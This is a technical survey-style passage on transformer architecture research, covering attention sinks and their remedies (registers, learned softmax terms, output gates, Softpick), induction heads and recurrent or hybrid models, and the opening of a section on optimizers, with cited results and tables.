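In vision transformers, the tokens are patches of an image. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that in DINOv2, an image model from Meta, 2.37% of patches ended up with vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These outliers were mostly in plain background areas. They appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes, and only after a third of training.

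To find out what the outliers contained, Darcet and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. A probe identified a normal patch's position 41.7% of the time, but an outlier's only 22.8%. A probe trained to name the type of aircraft in a picture was right 79.1% of the time when given one outlier patch, compared with 17.1% for one normal patch. They concluded that the network discards the local content of uninformative patches and uses the space to store information about the whole image.

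*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined individual numbers in the residual stream. At one layer of Llama 2 7B, at most four of about 40,000 activations were very large. The largest was around 2,600, while the median was 0.2. These large activations occurred at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and later layers concentrated their attention on those tokens.

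Sun and colleagues then set these four numbers to zero, which destroyed the model's ability to predict text and cut its average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values instead changed almost nothing, so the network was using them as constants. After normalization, these numbers make up almost all of such a token's vector, which probably explains why its key and value are nearly the same in every text.

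### Is the softmax responsible?

If heads use sinks because their weights must add up to one, sinks should disappear without that rule. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) tested this by replacing the softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 regardless of the others. Without normalization, no sinks formed in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

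Gemma 4 provides a more natural test. Many of its layers attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, so an image with many tokens can push the text before it out of reach. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measured how the tokens of a question about an image distributed their attention in those layers. When the image had about 1,080 tokens, it received 51–60% of the attention. When it had 261, the earlier text was within reach and received 37–49%, while the image's share fell to 14–19%. An image with fewer tokens should get less attention anyway, but the attention to its most-attended token also fell three- to fivefold. This suggests that the image had been receiving attention that would otherwise have gone to the text.

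The particular circuit that produces the sink seems to matter less. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced the sink in GPT-2 to three interacting components, including a learned bias in the queries. But models that lack any one of these components still form sinks. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a single number in the input to one feed-forward layer controls whether massive activations appear, and that its position differs between models. A fix aimed at one model's circuit might therefore fail in another, while a change to the softmax rule should work across models.

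But the rule alone isn't enough to produce a sink. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) removed almost all of the sink from a tiny model by changing only what they trained it to do.

### Remedies that came from the diagnosis

Xiao and colleagues' first remedy was to always keep the first four tokens in the cache, along with the most recent ones. Models then ran stably on texts of 4 million tokens, and up to 22.2 times as fast as when they recomputed the window for every new token. The method doesn't help a model remember text it has discarded.

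They also trained a 160-million-parameter model with a learned placeholder token at the start of every text. With that token as the only initial token kept in the cache, the model reached a perplexity of 18.01. An ordinary model reached 18.49 with one initial token and 18.05 with two.

Registers, the equivalent for images, are a few learned tokens added to the input and discarded at the end. When Darcet and colleagues added them to DINOv2, the outlier patches disappeared, and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, rose from 84.3% to 84.8%. The model's score on one test of finding objects without labels rose from 35.3 to 55.4. In OpenCLIP, another image model, the outliers also disappeared, but the object-finding score fell from 38.8 to 37.1.

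Darcet and colleagues acknowledge that a 2020 language-model paper had already proposed extra memory tokens, so their diagnosis led to a new use for an existing idea. The diagnosis may also be partly wrong. When Sun and colleagues replaced every register's contents with an average over 10,000 images, the largest model's accuracy stayed at 87.0%. If the registers stored information about each image, accuracy should have dropped. Sun and colleagues think registers act as constants, like massive activations. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes a way to get a similar effect without retraining, by editing the activations of the neurons that create the outliers.

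A third remedy, proposed by Evan Miller in 2023, changes the softmax itself by adding 1 to the denominator, so that the weights can add up to less than one. Xiao and colleagues write that observations of outliers in trained networks led to this proposal. But adding a fixed 1 has only a weak effect. The ten irrelevant tokens in the example, each scoring 0, would still share 10/11 of the attention unless training pushed their scores far below zero. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model with this change, it still depended on its first few tokens.

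In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the added term is learned separately for each head. With $b$ for the learned number, the weights are

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b}+\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_{im}}}.$$

If $b=6$, the ten irrelevant tokens together get $10/(403+10)\approx0.024$ of the attention, about as little as with a sink. No real token has to act as the sink. The model card cites both Miller's idea and attention sinks.

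### The output gate

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, took a different route. They compared more than 30 ways of adding gates to attention. The best one multiplies each number in a head's output by a learned factor between 0 and 1:

$$\text{head}'_i=\text{head}_i\odot\sigma(x_iW_g),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $x_i$ is the token's normalized vector, $W_g$ is a learned matrix and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. When the factors are near zero, the head outputs almost nothing, whatever its attention weights.

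Their main experiment trained models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token, on 400 billion tokens. The gate lowered average perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761, a drop in loss of about 0.045 nats, and raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 58.8% to 60.8%. It added 201 million parameters, but using the same number for extra query heads gave only about a quarter of the improvement. The first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

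They also trained dense models with 1.7 billion parameters, narrowing the feed-forward layers to keep the total size fixed. The gate lowered perplexity from 7.499 to 7.404 (about 0.013 nats) after 400 billion tokens, and from 6.180 to 6.130 (about 0.008 nats) after 3.5 trillion. The longer runs also used a higher learning rate and larger batches, so comparing the two gains doesn't isolate the effect of longer training.

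The gate also made training more stable. In a deeper version of the dense model, doubling the learning rate raised the ungated model's perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20, while the gated model's rose only from 7.29 to 7.33.

Qiu and colleagues also tested variants of the gate in the 15-billion-parameter model. The last column shows each variant's improvement in perplexity as a share of the best gate's improvement.

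| Gate | Attention to first token | Typical largest activation | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 0% |
| One factor per number | 4.8% | 94 | 100% |
| One factor per head | 7.3% | 98 | 88% |
| Factors shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 85% |
| On values, before averaging | 29.7% | 125 | 78% |
| Factors limited to 0.5–1 | 45.1% | 892 | 48% |
| Factors that ignore the input | 36.4% | 471 | 41% |

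The gate with factors limited to 0.5–1 can't switch a head off. It left the sinks almost intact but still produced nearly half of the improvement. Sharing factors between heads left a large sink and reduced the improvement by only 15%.

Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the gate's non-linearity. A value passes through one matrix on its way into a head and another on its way out. With nothing non-linear in between, the two act as a single, rather restricted matrix, and a gate removes that restriction. As evidence, they report that applying RMSNorm to each head's output instead of a gate gave 68% of the improvement. RMSNorm is non-linear, but it scales every output to a standard size, so it doesn't give a head a new way to output nothing.

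The gate is mostly a success for systematic trial and error, which was followed by a good analysis of why it worked. Bondarenko and colleagues had used gates in 2023 specifically to let attention heads do nothing without producing outliers, which made models hard to compress. Qiu and colleagues call this the work closest to their own, but they found their large gains in language modelling through a wider comparison.

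The gate and the learned denominator are also more alike than they look. If $S$ is the sum of $e^{s_{im}}$ over all the tokens, the weights in gpt-oss's version add up to

$$\frac{S}{e^b+S}=\sigma(\ln S-b).$$

The head's output is therefore the ordinary softmax output multiplied by a sigmoid gate, which opens when some token matches the query well. This may explain why the sink term and the output gate gave similar results when *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) trained models with each from scratch. Averages over ten benchmarks were 40.3 with the sink term and 40.4 with the output gate at 0.6 billion parameters, 43.3 and 42.7 at 1 billion, and 46.4 and 46.3 at 2 billion.

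### Softpick removes sinks completely

Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, designed a replacement for the softmax with the explicit aim of eliminating sinks and massive activations. For scores $x_1,\dots,x_N$, it computes

$$\text{Softpick}(x)_i=\frac{\max(e^{x_i}-1,\,0)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lvert e^{x_j}-1\rvert}.$$

A token with a score of zero or less gets no attention. With scores of 2, 0 and −1, the weights are 0.91, 0 and 0. If every score is negative, all the weights are zero and the head outputs zero. Negative scores still count in the denominator, so they receive gradients and the weights can add up to less than one.

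Zuhri and colleagues first tried a version in which negative scores didn't count in the denominator. It could ignore tokens, but the positive weights still had to add up to one. They compared it with other designs in short training runs of models with 340 million parameters. Here a head counts as having a sink if it gives the first token more than 30% of its attention on average.

| Attention | Heads with sinks | Largest activation |
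|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 34.9% | 271 |
| First version of Softpick | 25.6% | 312 |
| Softmax with 1 added to the denominator | 16.4% | 84 |
| Learned term, as in gpt-oss | 8.8% | 107 |
| Output gate | 2.0% | 49 |
| Softpick | 0.0% | 59 |

The first two rows are good evidence for the softmax explanation, because letting heads ignore tokens changed little when the weights still had to add up to one.

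But removing sinks didn't make the models better at predicting text. At 340 million parameters and 52 billion tokens, Softpick's final training loss was within 0.004 of softmax's. At 1.8 billion parameters and 104 billion tokens, its loss was 0.12 higher than softmax's, and it was less accurate on all four downstream tasks. Zuhri and colleagues suspect that one cause is heads that stop working. By the end of training, 21% of heads in the larger model output almost nothing for at least 95% of tokens, compared with 9% in the smaller one. They also suspect that many negative scores make the denominator too large and weaken the signal from the few relevant tokens.

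Softpick scored well in a later benchmark by Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, but the paper defines it as $\max(\text{softmax}(x)_i-1/n,\,0)$, which is a different function from the original. For scores of 2, 0 and −1, the only positive weight is 0.51 under this definition, compared with 0.91 under the original. The benchmark result may therefore not apply to the original design.

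### Are sinks a defect?

There is a strong case that sinks are useful. Each layer of attention mixes information from different tokens, and a deep network can mix too much. A 2025 paper by Barbero and colleagues, cited by Zuhri and colleagues, argues that sinks prevent this by letting a head do almost nothing. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that softmax transformers must form sinks for tasks in which a head should act only after a trigger. Sinks also don't seem to hurt ordinary prediction. When Sun and colleagues gave a GPT-2 model explicit constants to attend to, its massive activations disappeared, but it performed no better than the standard model.

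The oddities in trained attention also cause problems. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that activations in Gemma 3 exceeded 65,536, roughly the largest number that a common 16-bit format can hold, and caused numerical failures. Large outliers also make it harder to compress a model by storing its numbers with less precision. In vision transformers, sinks overwrite information about parts of the image.

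Sinks may also make it harder to extend a model to longer texts. Qiu and colleagues trained models on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and at that length the gated model scored 79.8 on RULER, a long-text benchmark, and the ungated model scored 79.5. They then extended both to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, which slows RoPE's rotations. At the new length, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated model 31.7. They suspect that the slower rotations disturb the sinks the ungated model depends on, but offer no rigorous explanation.

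So attention heads do need a way to do nothing, and the trouble comes from using an ordinary token for it. This fits the view that understanding removes obstacles, since a better way to do nothing can at most remove the harm caused by the improvised one.

### Cheaper attention needed no theory of sinks

The most widespread changes to attention came from the need to shrink the KV cache rather than from oddities in trained attention. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. A layer with $n$ key-value heads and vectors of length $d_h$ stores $2nd_h$ numbers per token. The larger gpt-oss model has 64 query heads per layer but only 8 key-value heads with vectors of length 64, so each layer stores 1,024 numbers per token instead of 8,192. Half of its 36 layers attend to the whole text. At the maximum length of 131,072 tokens and two bytes per number, the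 cache for those layers takes about 4.8 gigabytes instead of 39.

Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compresses each token's vector $x_j$ into a shorter one and caches only that:

$$c_j=W_{\text{down}}x_j,\qquad k_j=W_Kc_j,\qquad v_j=W_Vc_j .$$

A small extra part of the key encodes the token's position. Anyone can see why these designs help by counting the numbers in the cache, without looking inside a trained model.

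The same pressure to shrink the cache still drives most redesigns of attention. According to DeepSeek (2026), its V4-Pro model needs 10% as much cache as its predecessor at a million tokens, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) compresses the cache further. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) gives cache growth as the reason for combining full attention with a kind that needs less cache, used in three of every four layers.

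But some of these savings make sinks more important. If a layer sees only the last 128 tokens, it soon can't see the first one. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) shows how this can hurt performance. Xiaomi trained versions of a 32-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens and tested them on MMLU, BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks), and MATH.

| Attention | MMLU | BBH | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
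| Every layer sees the whole text | 57.3 | 54.7 | 9.5 |
| Most layers see 128 tokens | 54.9 | 52.4 | 8.9 |
| Most layers see 128 tokens, with a learned sink term | 58.3 | 56.1 | 10.3 |

The sink term turned a loss into a small gain in a design that cuts the cache for long texts almost sixfold. This is the best evidence that the diagnosis of attention sinks matters in large models, although Xiaomi says the theory behind sinks is still unsettled.

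### Which remedies did open models keep?

Both the learned term and the output gate now appear in large open models. Alibaba's Qwen team developed the gate and uses it in Qwen3-Next. Rizwan and colleagues report that Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, has a gate in each of the 24 layers that attend to the whole text.

| Model | Sink remedy | How it saves memory |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, 2025 | Learned term | Shared keys and values, 128-token windows in half the layers |
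| Qwen3-Next, 2025 | Output gate | Fixed-size memory in most layers |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, 2026 | Learned term | 128-token windows in 39 of 48 layers |
| DeepSeek-V4, 2026 | Learned term | Compressed and sparse attention |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | Output gate | Fixed-size memory in 69 of 93 layers, latent attention in the rest |

The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) groups gates and learned biases together as explicit alternatives to sinks. It puts replacements for the softmax, such as Softpick, in its other group, methods meant to remove the cause of sinks. All five models in the table use a method from the first group.

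Adoption doesn't show that a remedy works as intended. Rizwan and colleagues point out that Kimi K3's report gives benchmark scores at a million tokens but doesn't measure sinks. In their own models, which had only about a million parameters, the gate didn't produce the reduction in sinks that Qiu and colleagues had found. Results from such small models are weak evidence about Kimi K3, but measuring sinks in the full model would be worthwhile.

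### What would show that the diagnosis caused the gain?

Potts says that the study of outliers and sinks has led to "numerous fundamental improvements". The history of the learned term supports a link between the study and the design. Researchers observed outliers and sinks, Miller and others proposed changes to the softmax, and OpenAI cited that work when it used a learned term. The history of the gate gives weaker support, because Qiu and colleagues found the best version by comparing many.

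A controlled experiment is needed to tell whether removing sinks itself improves predictions. Xiaomi didn't report a model that combined the learned term with full attention in every layer, so its results don't show whether the term helps attention in general or only repairs attention over short windows. A better test would train models with full attention at several compute budgets, using the learned term, the output gate, both, or neither. It would also include RMSNorm on each head's output, and would measure loss, sinks and performance on texts longer than those in training.

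If the benefit comes from removing sinks, the learned term and the gate should each improve the model by about the same amount, and using both should help little more than using one. RMSNorm should help much less. If RMSNorm helps nearly as much as the gate, or if adding the gate to a model that already has the learned term still gives most of the gate's usual gain, then most of the benefit comes from something else.

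## Did induction heads help build cheaper alternatives to attention?

Induction heads did help, though more by giving researchers a test for new models than by giving them a design to copy. Potts credits their discovery with leading to two models, H3 and Based. Both replace most or all full attention with a fixed-size memory, which reduces the compute needed to process long texts. Newer designs have overtaken both, but many current models still use one small component of H3, and the finding that fixed-size memories are bad at recalling earlier text still holds.

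### A circuit that copies from earlier text

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in small transformers in 2021. An induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer. If each word is one token, "Byron" is a good guess for the next token after "Ada Byron met Ada".

1. In the earlier layer, a head attends from each token to the one just before it and copies information about that token. The vector for "Byron" now records that "Ada" came before it.
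2. In the later layer, the query of the second "Ada" matches the keys of tokens that came after an "Ada". The induction head therefore attends to "Byron" and raises the probability that "Byron" comes next.

The circuit needs at least two layers, because the vector for "Byron" contains nothing about "Ada" until the first head copies it there. The circuit works for any pair of tokens, even a pair that never occurred in training.

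Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that this circuit may explain most in-context learning, which they measured by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. They followed 34 transformers through training and found that in-context learning improved suddenly early on, just as induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning, but for large models the evidence was only correlational.

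A later paper on somewhat larger models, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on an artificial prediction task. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. This is good evidence that induction heads matter for copying patterns, but it doesn't show that they account for most in-context learning on ordinary text.

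### Why a fixed-size memory struggles

Attention can find "Byron" because the KV cache holds a key and a value for every earlier token. A recurrent layer instead folds each token into a state that never grows. In linear attention, one of the simplest kinds, the state is a matrix $S$:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_tk_t^{\top},\qquad o_t=S_tq_t=\sum_{j\le t}(k_j\cdot q_t)\,v_j .$$

Suppose all keys have length 1 and the query equals the key stored with "Byron". The output is then the value for "Byron" plus a share of every other value whose key overlaps with that key. If each key has 64 numbers, at most 64 keys can avoid overlapping with one another, so a 65th must interfere with at least one of them.

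No design can eliminate the need for memory. If a text gives each of 100 people one of 1,024 codes, there are $1{,}024^{100}$ possible assignments, and the layer's state needs at least 1,000 bits to distinguish them. The layer also has to store the codes before anyone asks for one.

### H3 copies the two steps

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, wanted to know why state space models were worse than transformers at language. These models update their state by

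$$x_i=Ax_{i-1}+Bu_i,\qquad y_i=Cx_i+Du_i ,$$

where $u_i$ is the input. In the models of that time, the matrices were the same for every token, so a layer couldn't store one token and skip another because of what they were.

Fu and colleagues tested models on two artificial tasks, citing Olsson and colleagues' argument that such tasks account for most in-context learning. In the induction task, a model must recall the token that followed a special marker. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3", then a key such as "a", and must produce 2. An earlier state space model, S4D, scored 36% on the induction task and 86% on associative recall, while attention scored 100% on both.

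The failures suggested two missing abilities: remembering a token that came after a particular event, and comparing tokens across the text. H3 adds both:

$$Q\odot\text{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\text{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K)\odot V\big).$$

The shift layer moves each entry of its state down one place, so the state holds the last few tokens. When the model reads "2", the shifted key shows that "a" came before it, and the first multiplication passes the value for "2" to the diagonal layer, which stores it. When "a" appears again, multiplying by $Q$ outputs that value. The shift does the same job as the first head in the induction circuit, and the multiplications do the matching.

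H3 scored 100% and 99.8% on the tasks, and it also improved on real text. The models below have about 125 million parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens.

| Layers | Perplexity alone | With two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 20.6 | |

As the last column shows, H3's lead over Gated State Spaces, another earlier model, fell from 3.0 points to 0.2 once both had two attention layers. If a model has a little attention to do the recall, a recurrent layer designed for recall adds much less. Fu and colleagues scaled the version with attention, not pure H3, to 2.7 billion parameters. It reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large collection of text, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a public transformer of the same size.

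### Zoology finds that the test was too easy

A year later, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters for *Zoology* (2023). Transformers still beat H3 and two other efficient alternatives to attention, Hyena and RWKV. The researchers separated out tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the text but rare in the training data, such as "Rice" after a second "Tim". These were only 6.4% of tokens, but they accounted for 82% of the gap between transformers and the alternatives on average.

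Though few, these tokens accounted for most of the gap in loss between H3 and the transformer at about 360 million parameters. H3's loss on them was about 0.89 nats higher, which adds 0.057 nats when averaged over all tokens. That is about 60% of the total gap of 0.095 nats (Arora and colleagues report 66%). Making the model larger didn't easily fix the problem, since a 70-million-parameter transformer had a perplexity of 2.41 on these tokens, while a Hyena model 20 times larger had 3.43.

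This was surprising, because H3 and Hyena could solve associative recall. But the artificial test had only one question, always in the same place, and a tiny vocabulary. Predicting real text requires many recalls at varying distances. Arora and colleagues designed a harder test with many questions, called multi-query associative recall. Two-layer transformers solved it at every length tested with vectors of only 64 numbers, while the alternatives needed longer vectors for longer texts.

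They then tested the diagnosis by adding attention to three layers of a minimal convolution model. These are the results at about 360 million parameters.

| Model | Perplexity, all tokens | Rare repeated pairs | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |
| Minimal convolution model | 11.01 | 5.98 | 11.52 |
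| + attention at random tokens | 12.94 | 6.17 | 13.62 |
| + attention at tokens seen before | 9.54 | 2.35 | 10.50 |
| + attention at all tokens | 8.59 | 1.95 | 8.91 |

Using attention only at previously seen tokens nearly closed the gap, and random attention didn't help at this size, which is strong evidence for the diagnosis. But using attention at every token also lowered perplexity on the other tokens from 10.50 to 8.91, so attention clearly does more than repeat exact pairs.

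### Based trades memory for recall

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) introduced the next design, Based, in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*. They proved that the state of any recurrent model must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text to solve multi-query recall exactly. They also suspected that linear attention is too imprecise to compare neighbouring tokens. Based therefore combines linear attention over the whole text with ordinary attention over windows as small as 64 tokens. Engineers can enlarge the state to improve recall or shrink it to save memory.

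All the models in this table trained on the same 10 billion tokens. The last column shows accuracy at extracting facts from documents.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Rare repeated pairs | Facts extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 360M | 8.39 | 1.87 | 58.0% |
| Based | 363M | 8.65 | 2.07 | 11.7% |
| Mamba | 358M | 8.64 | 2.21 | 6.5% |
| H3 | 362M | 10.60 | 4.88 | 0.6% |
| Transformer | 1.33B | 7.26 | 1.74 | 73.2% |
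| Based | 1.35B | 7.43 | 1.87 | 24.4% |
| Mamba | 1.32B | 7.48 | 1.96 | 12.9% |

At the larger size, Based generated text about 24 times as fast as the transformer with similar perplexity, but extracted only a third as many facts. H3 had already fallen far behind. According to the survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), Mamba replaced H3's fixed construction with updates that depend on the input, so the layer can learn what to store.

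### Choosing architectures with small tasks

Researchers also began using recall tasks to compare designs quickly. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (Poli, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) used six tasks on which models can be trained in minutes: three kinds of recall, selective copying, compression and memorization. Interpretability research inspired some of these tasks. The compression task, for example, was based on evidence that early layers gather information from several tokens into one.

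They then trained over 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Designs that scored better on the tasks tended to have lower perplexity for the same training compute, especially within one family of designs. The best hybrids had up to 20% lower perplexity than standard models with the same compute. The reported correlation, however, is for a training budget of $2\times10^{19}$ operations. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 2,400 times as many, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

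Zeyuan Allen-Zhu has tested predictions at that larger scale. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) introduced Canon layers, which came out of experiments on artificial tasks with models of under 100 million parameters. A Canon layer mixes each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it:

$$h'_t=h_t+\sum_{i=0}^{3}w_i\odot h_{t-i},$$

where the $w$ are learned. It can do the first step of the induction circuit, leaving attention free for other work. The idea has precedents, including H3's shift and Primer, a transformer variant from an automated search.

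In ordinary language models with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the benefit was generally smaller than the variation between random seeds. A later part of the series, *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026), repeated the comparison with better data and at least ten times as many tokens. This time, Canon raised the average benchmark score in every matched pair of transformers, though it made little difference to Mamba2, a recurrent model, at two of the three sizes. The table shows the transformer results.

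| Parameters (1T tokens) | MMLU without Canon | MMLU with Canon | Tokens saved | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 44.5 | 47.0 | 25% | 1.3 |
| 3B | 53.2 | 56.1 | 32% | 1.5 |
| 8B | 60.6 | 62.4 | 28% | 1.4 |

The compute-equivalent gains are based only on the tokens saved, so they exclude the extra time per step, which is 2–3% with optimized code. The gains look similar across the three sizes, though three sizes are too few to establish a trend. The Canon models also used RoPE on only a quarter of each head's numbers, so some of the gain may come from that change.

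The induction circuit explains only a little of Canon's benefit. In the 2025 experiments on multi-step recall, a Canon layer in the first block alone recovered only a small fraction of the gain, most of which came from later layers. The circuit helps explain why mixing neighbouring tokens is useful, but researchers learned how much it could help from artificial tasks.

### Larger recurrent models still recall poorly

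Allen-Zhu also gave models five sentences, each with one person's year of birth, mixed unrelated Wikipedia text in between, and asked for one of the years. These are the results for 8-billion-parameter models, including versions with Canon layers.

| Unrelated tokens | Transformers | Recurrent models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 99% | At least 99% |
| 500 | At least 99.5% | 95–98% |
| 2,000 | Above 97% | At most 68% |
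| 4,000 | Up to 95% | At most 50% |

Most of the same recurrent models did at least as well as a plain transformer on a standard average of 13 benchmarks. The state in each block held about a million numbers, which is ample room for five names and years, so the memory limit that Arora and colleagues proved can't explain this failure. The models seem to have trouble learning what to store or how to read it back, and Allen-Zhu doesn't rule out that much longer training would fix that.

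### What current hybrids kept

Large models now often combine recurrent layers with some full attention. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter Nvidia model that mixes attention with Mamba layers, and Nvidia used the same kind of hybrid again in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Next, one layer in four uses full attention and the rest use Gated DeltaNet, which updates its state by

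$$S_t=\alpha_tS_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-\alpha_tS_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}.$$

It first reads what the state already returns for a key, then writes only the correction, which reduces the interference in plain linear attention.

Developers give different reasons for these hybrids. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) cites benchmarks in which the hybrid beat full attention on 8 of 9 tests, but concedes that these results don't isolate the cause. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives a theoretical reason, arguing that hybrids can express tasks, such as executing code, that neither kind of layer can express alone. By this argument, recurrent layers add an ability as well as saving memory. The paper also reports that a 7-billion-parameter hybrid outperformed Olmo 3, a similar model. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes a similar division of work,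 in which attention retrieves information and recurrence tracks a changing state.

The share of full attention that hybrid models usually keep fits recall results better than perplexity results. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) found that increasing this share hardly affected language modelling but improved recall. Most designs approached or exceeded a full transformer's recall when one layer in four used full attention. A team that looked only at perplexity would have had little reason to keep that much full attention.

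The developer MiniMax found that benchmarks can miss a model's weaknesses. Its *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* explains that the company's small hybrids matched full attention on standard tests, but a larger one was clearly worse at reasoning that combined several facts. MiniMax developed proxy tests for this weakness but returned to full attention for M2. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that the company's next model, M3, uses a new sparse form of attention.

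*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) found that some attention heads gather a passage's meaning into one token and others retrieve it from that token. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) locates these heads in a trained transformer, keeps them, and replaces the rest with recurrent layers. The resulting hybrids have far fewer attention heads than earlier ones but are about as accurate. This is a clearer case of design based on understanding than H3, because measurements of the circuit determine which heads are kept.

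### Did the diagnosis outlast the designs?

Induction heads did help, for the most part. Recurrent models still recall poorly at 8 billion parameters, and hybrids still keep some full attention. H3's shift also survives in a simpler form, as the short convolutions in Mamba and Gated DeltaNet, which Allen-Zhu traces to H3. People chose to have these convolutions connect neighbouring tokens, and training sets the weights. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that in Qwen3.5 a convolution over four tokens supplies local position, because the layers containing it can't use RoPE. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) also keeps the convolution, and its hybrid version adds windowed attention for local shifts and comparisons, much as Based did.

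But the discovery of induction heads deserves only part of the credit. Associative recall is a much older problem, and Fu and colleagues took their version from a 2016 paper. Induction heads gave them a reason to think the problem mattered for language. *Zoology* then found the remaining weakness by sorting prediction errors, without looking inside the networks. Hybrids also worked before *Zoology* explained why, and the same order held for pre-norm.

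### Can small tasks predict large models?

H3 passed associative recall almost perfectly but still lagged on real text, so results on a small task can mislead. A medium-sized experiment on real text can also mislead, as one did with Canon when it failed to detect a gain that small tasks had predicted. These cases are too few to give a success rate. Allen-Zhu also mainly tested designs that had already done well on the artificial tasks, so the results can't show how often designs that do poorly on such tasks also do poorly on real text.

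A better test would start with a dozen or more designs, including some that score badly. Researchers could use a shared set of tasks, such as the one Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues built for *Tasklets* (2026) because differences between tasks make studies hard to compare. They would publish a predicted ranking before training every design at several scales with equal tuning, up to at least 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. At Allen-Zhu's estimate of $100,000 a run, training twelve designs with two learning rates each would cost about $2.4 million at the largest scale.

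The small tasks would have to predict the final ranking better than the loss of a small language model trained with the same amount of compute. The final measurements should include recall as well as perplexity, because perplexity alone could rank a transformer and a recurrent model with poor recall about equally. Some skills may still be too weak to compare. When Allen-Zhu asked for a birth year that required linking two statements, almost every model scored near the chance level of one third, and even the 8-billion-parameter transformers were right only about half the time.

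## Do optimizer gains shrink as models grow?

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), the most careful comparison so far, found that the gains shrink as models grow. AdamW, the usual choice, needed about 1.4 times as much training data as the best new optimizers at 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as much at 1.2 billion. A 2026 method recovers part of the lost gain, and developers of some of the largest open models have adopted one of the new optimizers, Muon, despite the shrinking gains. The case that theory has led practice is also strongest for optimizers, because an update rule is short enough to analyse.

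### From gradient descent to Adam

Let $w$ be one weight, $g_t$ its gradient at step $t$ and $\eta$ the learning rate. Plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam update the weight by

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta g_t,\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta m_t,\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon},$$

using the running averages

$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2 .$$

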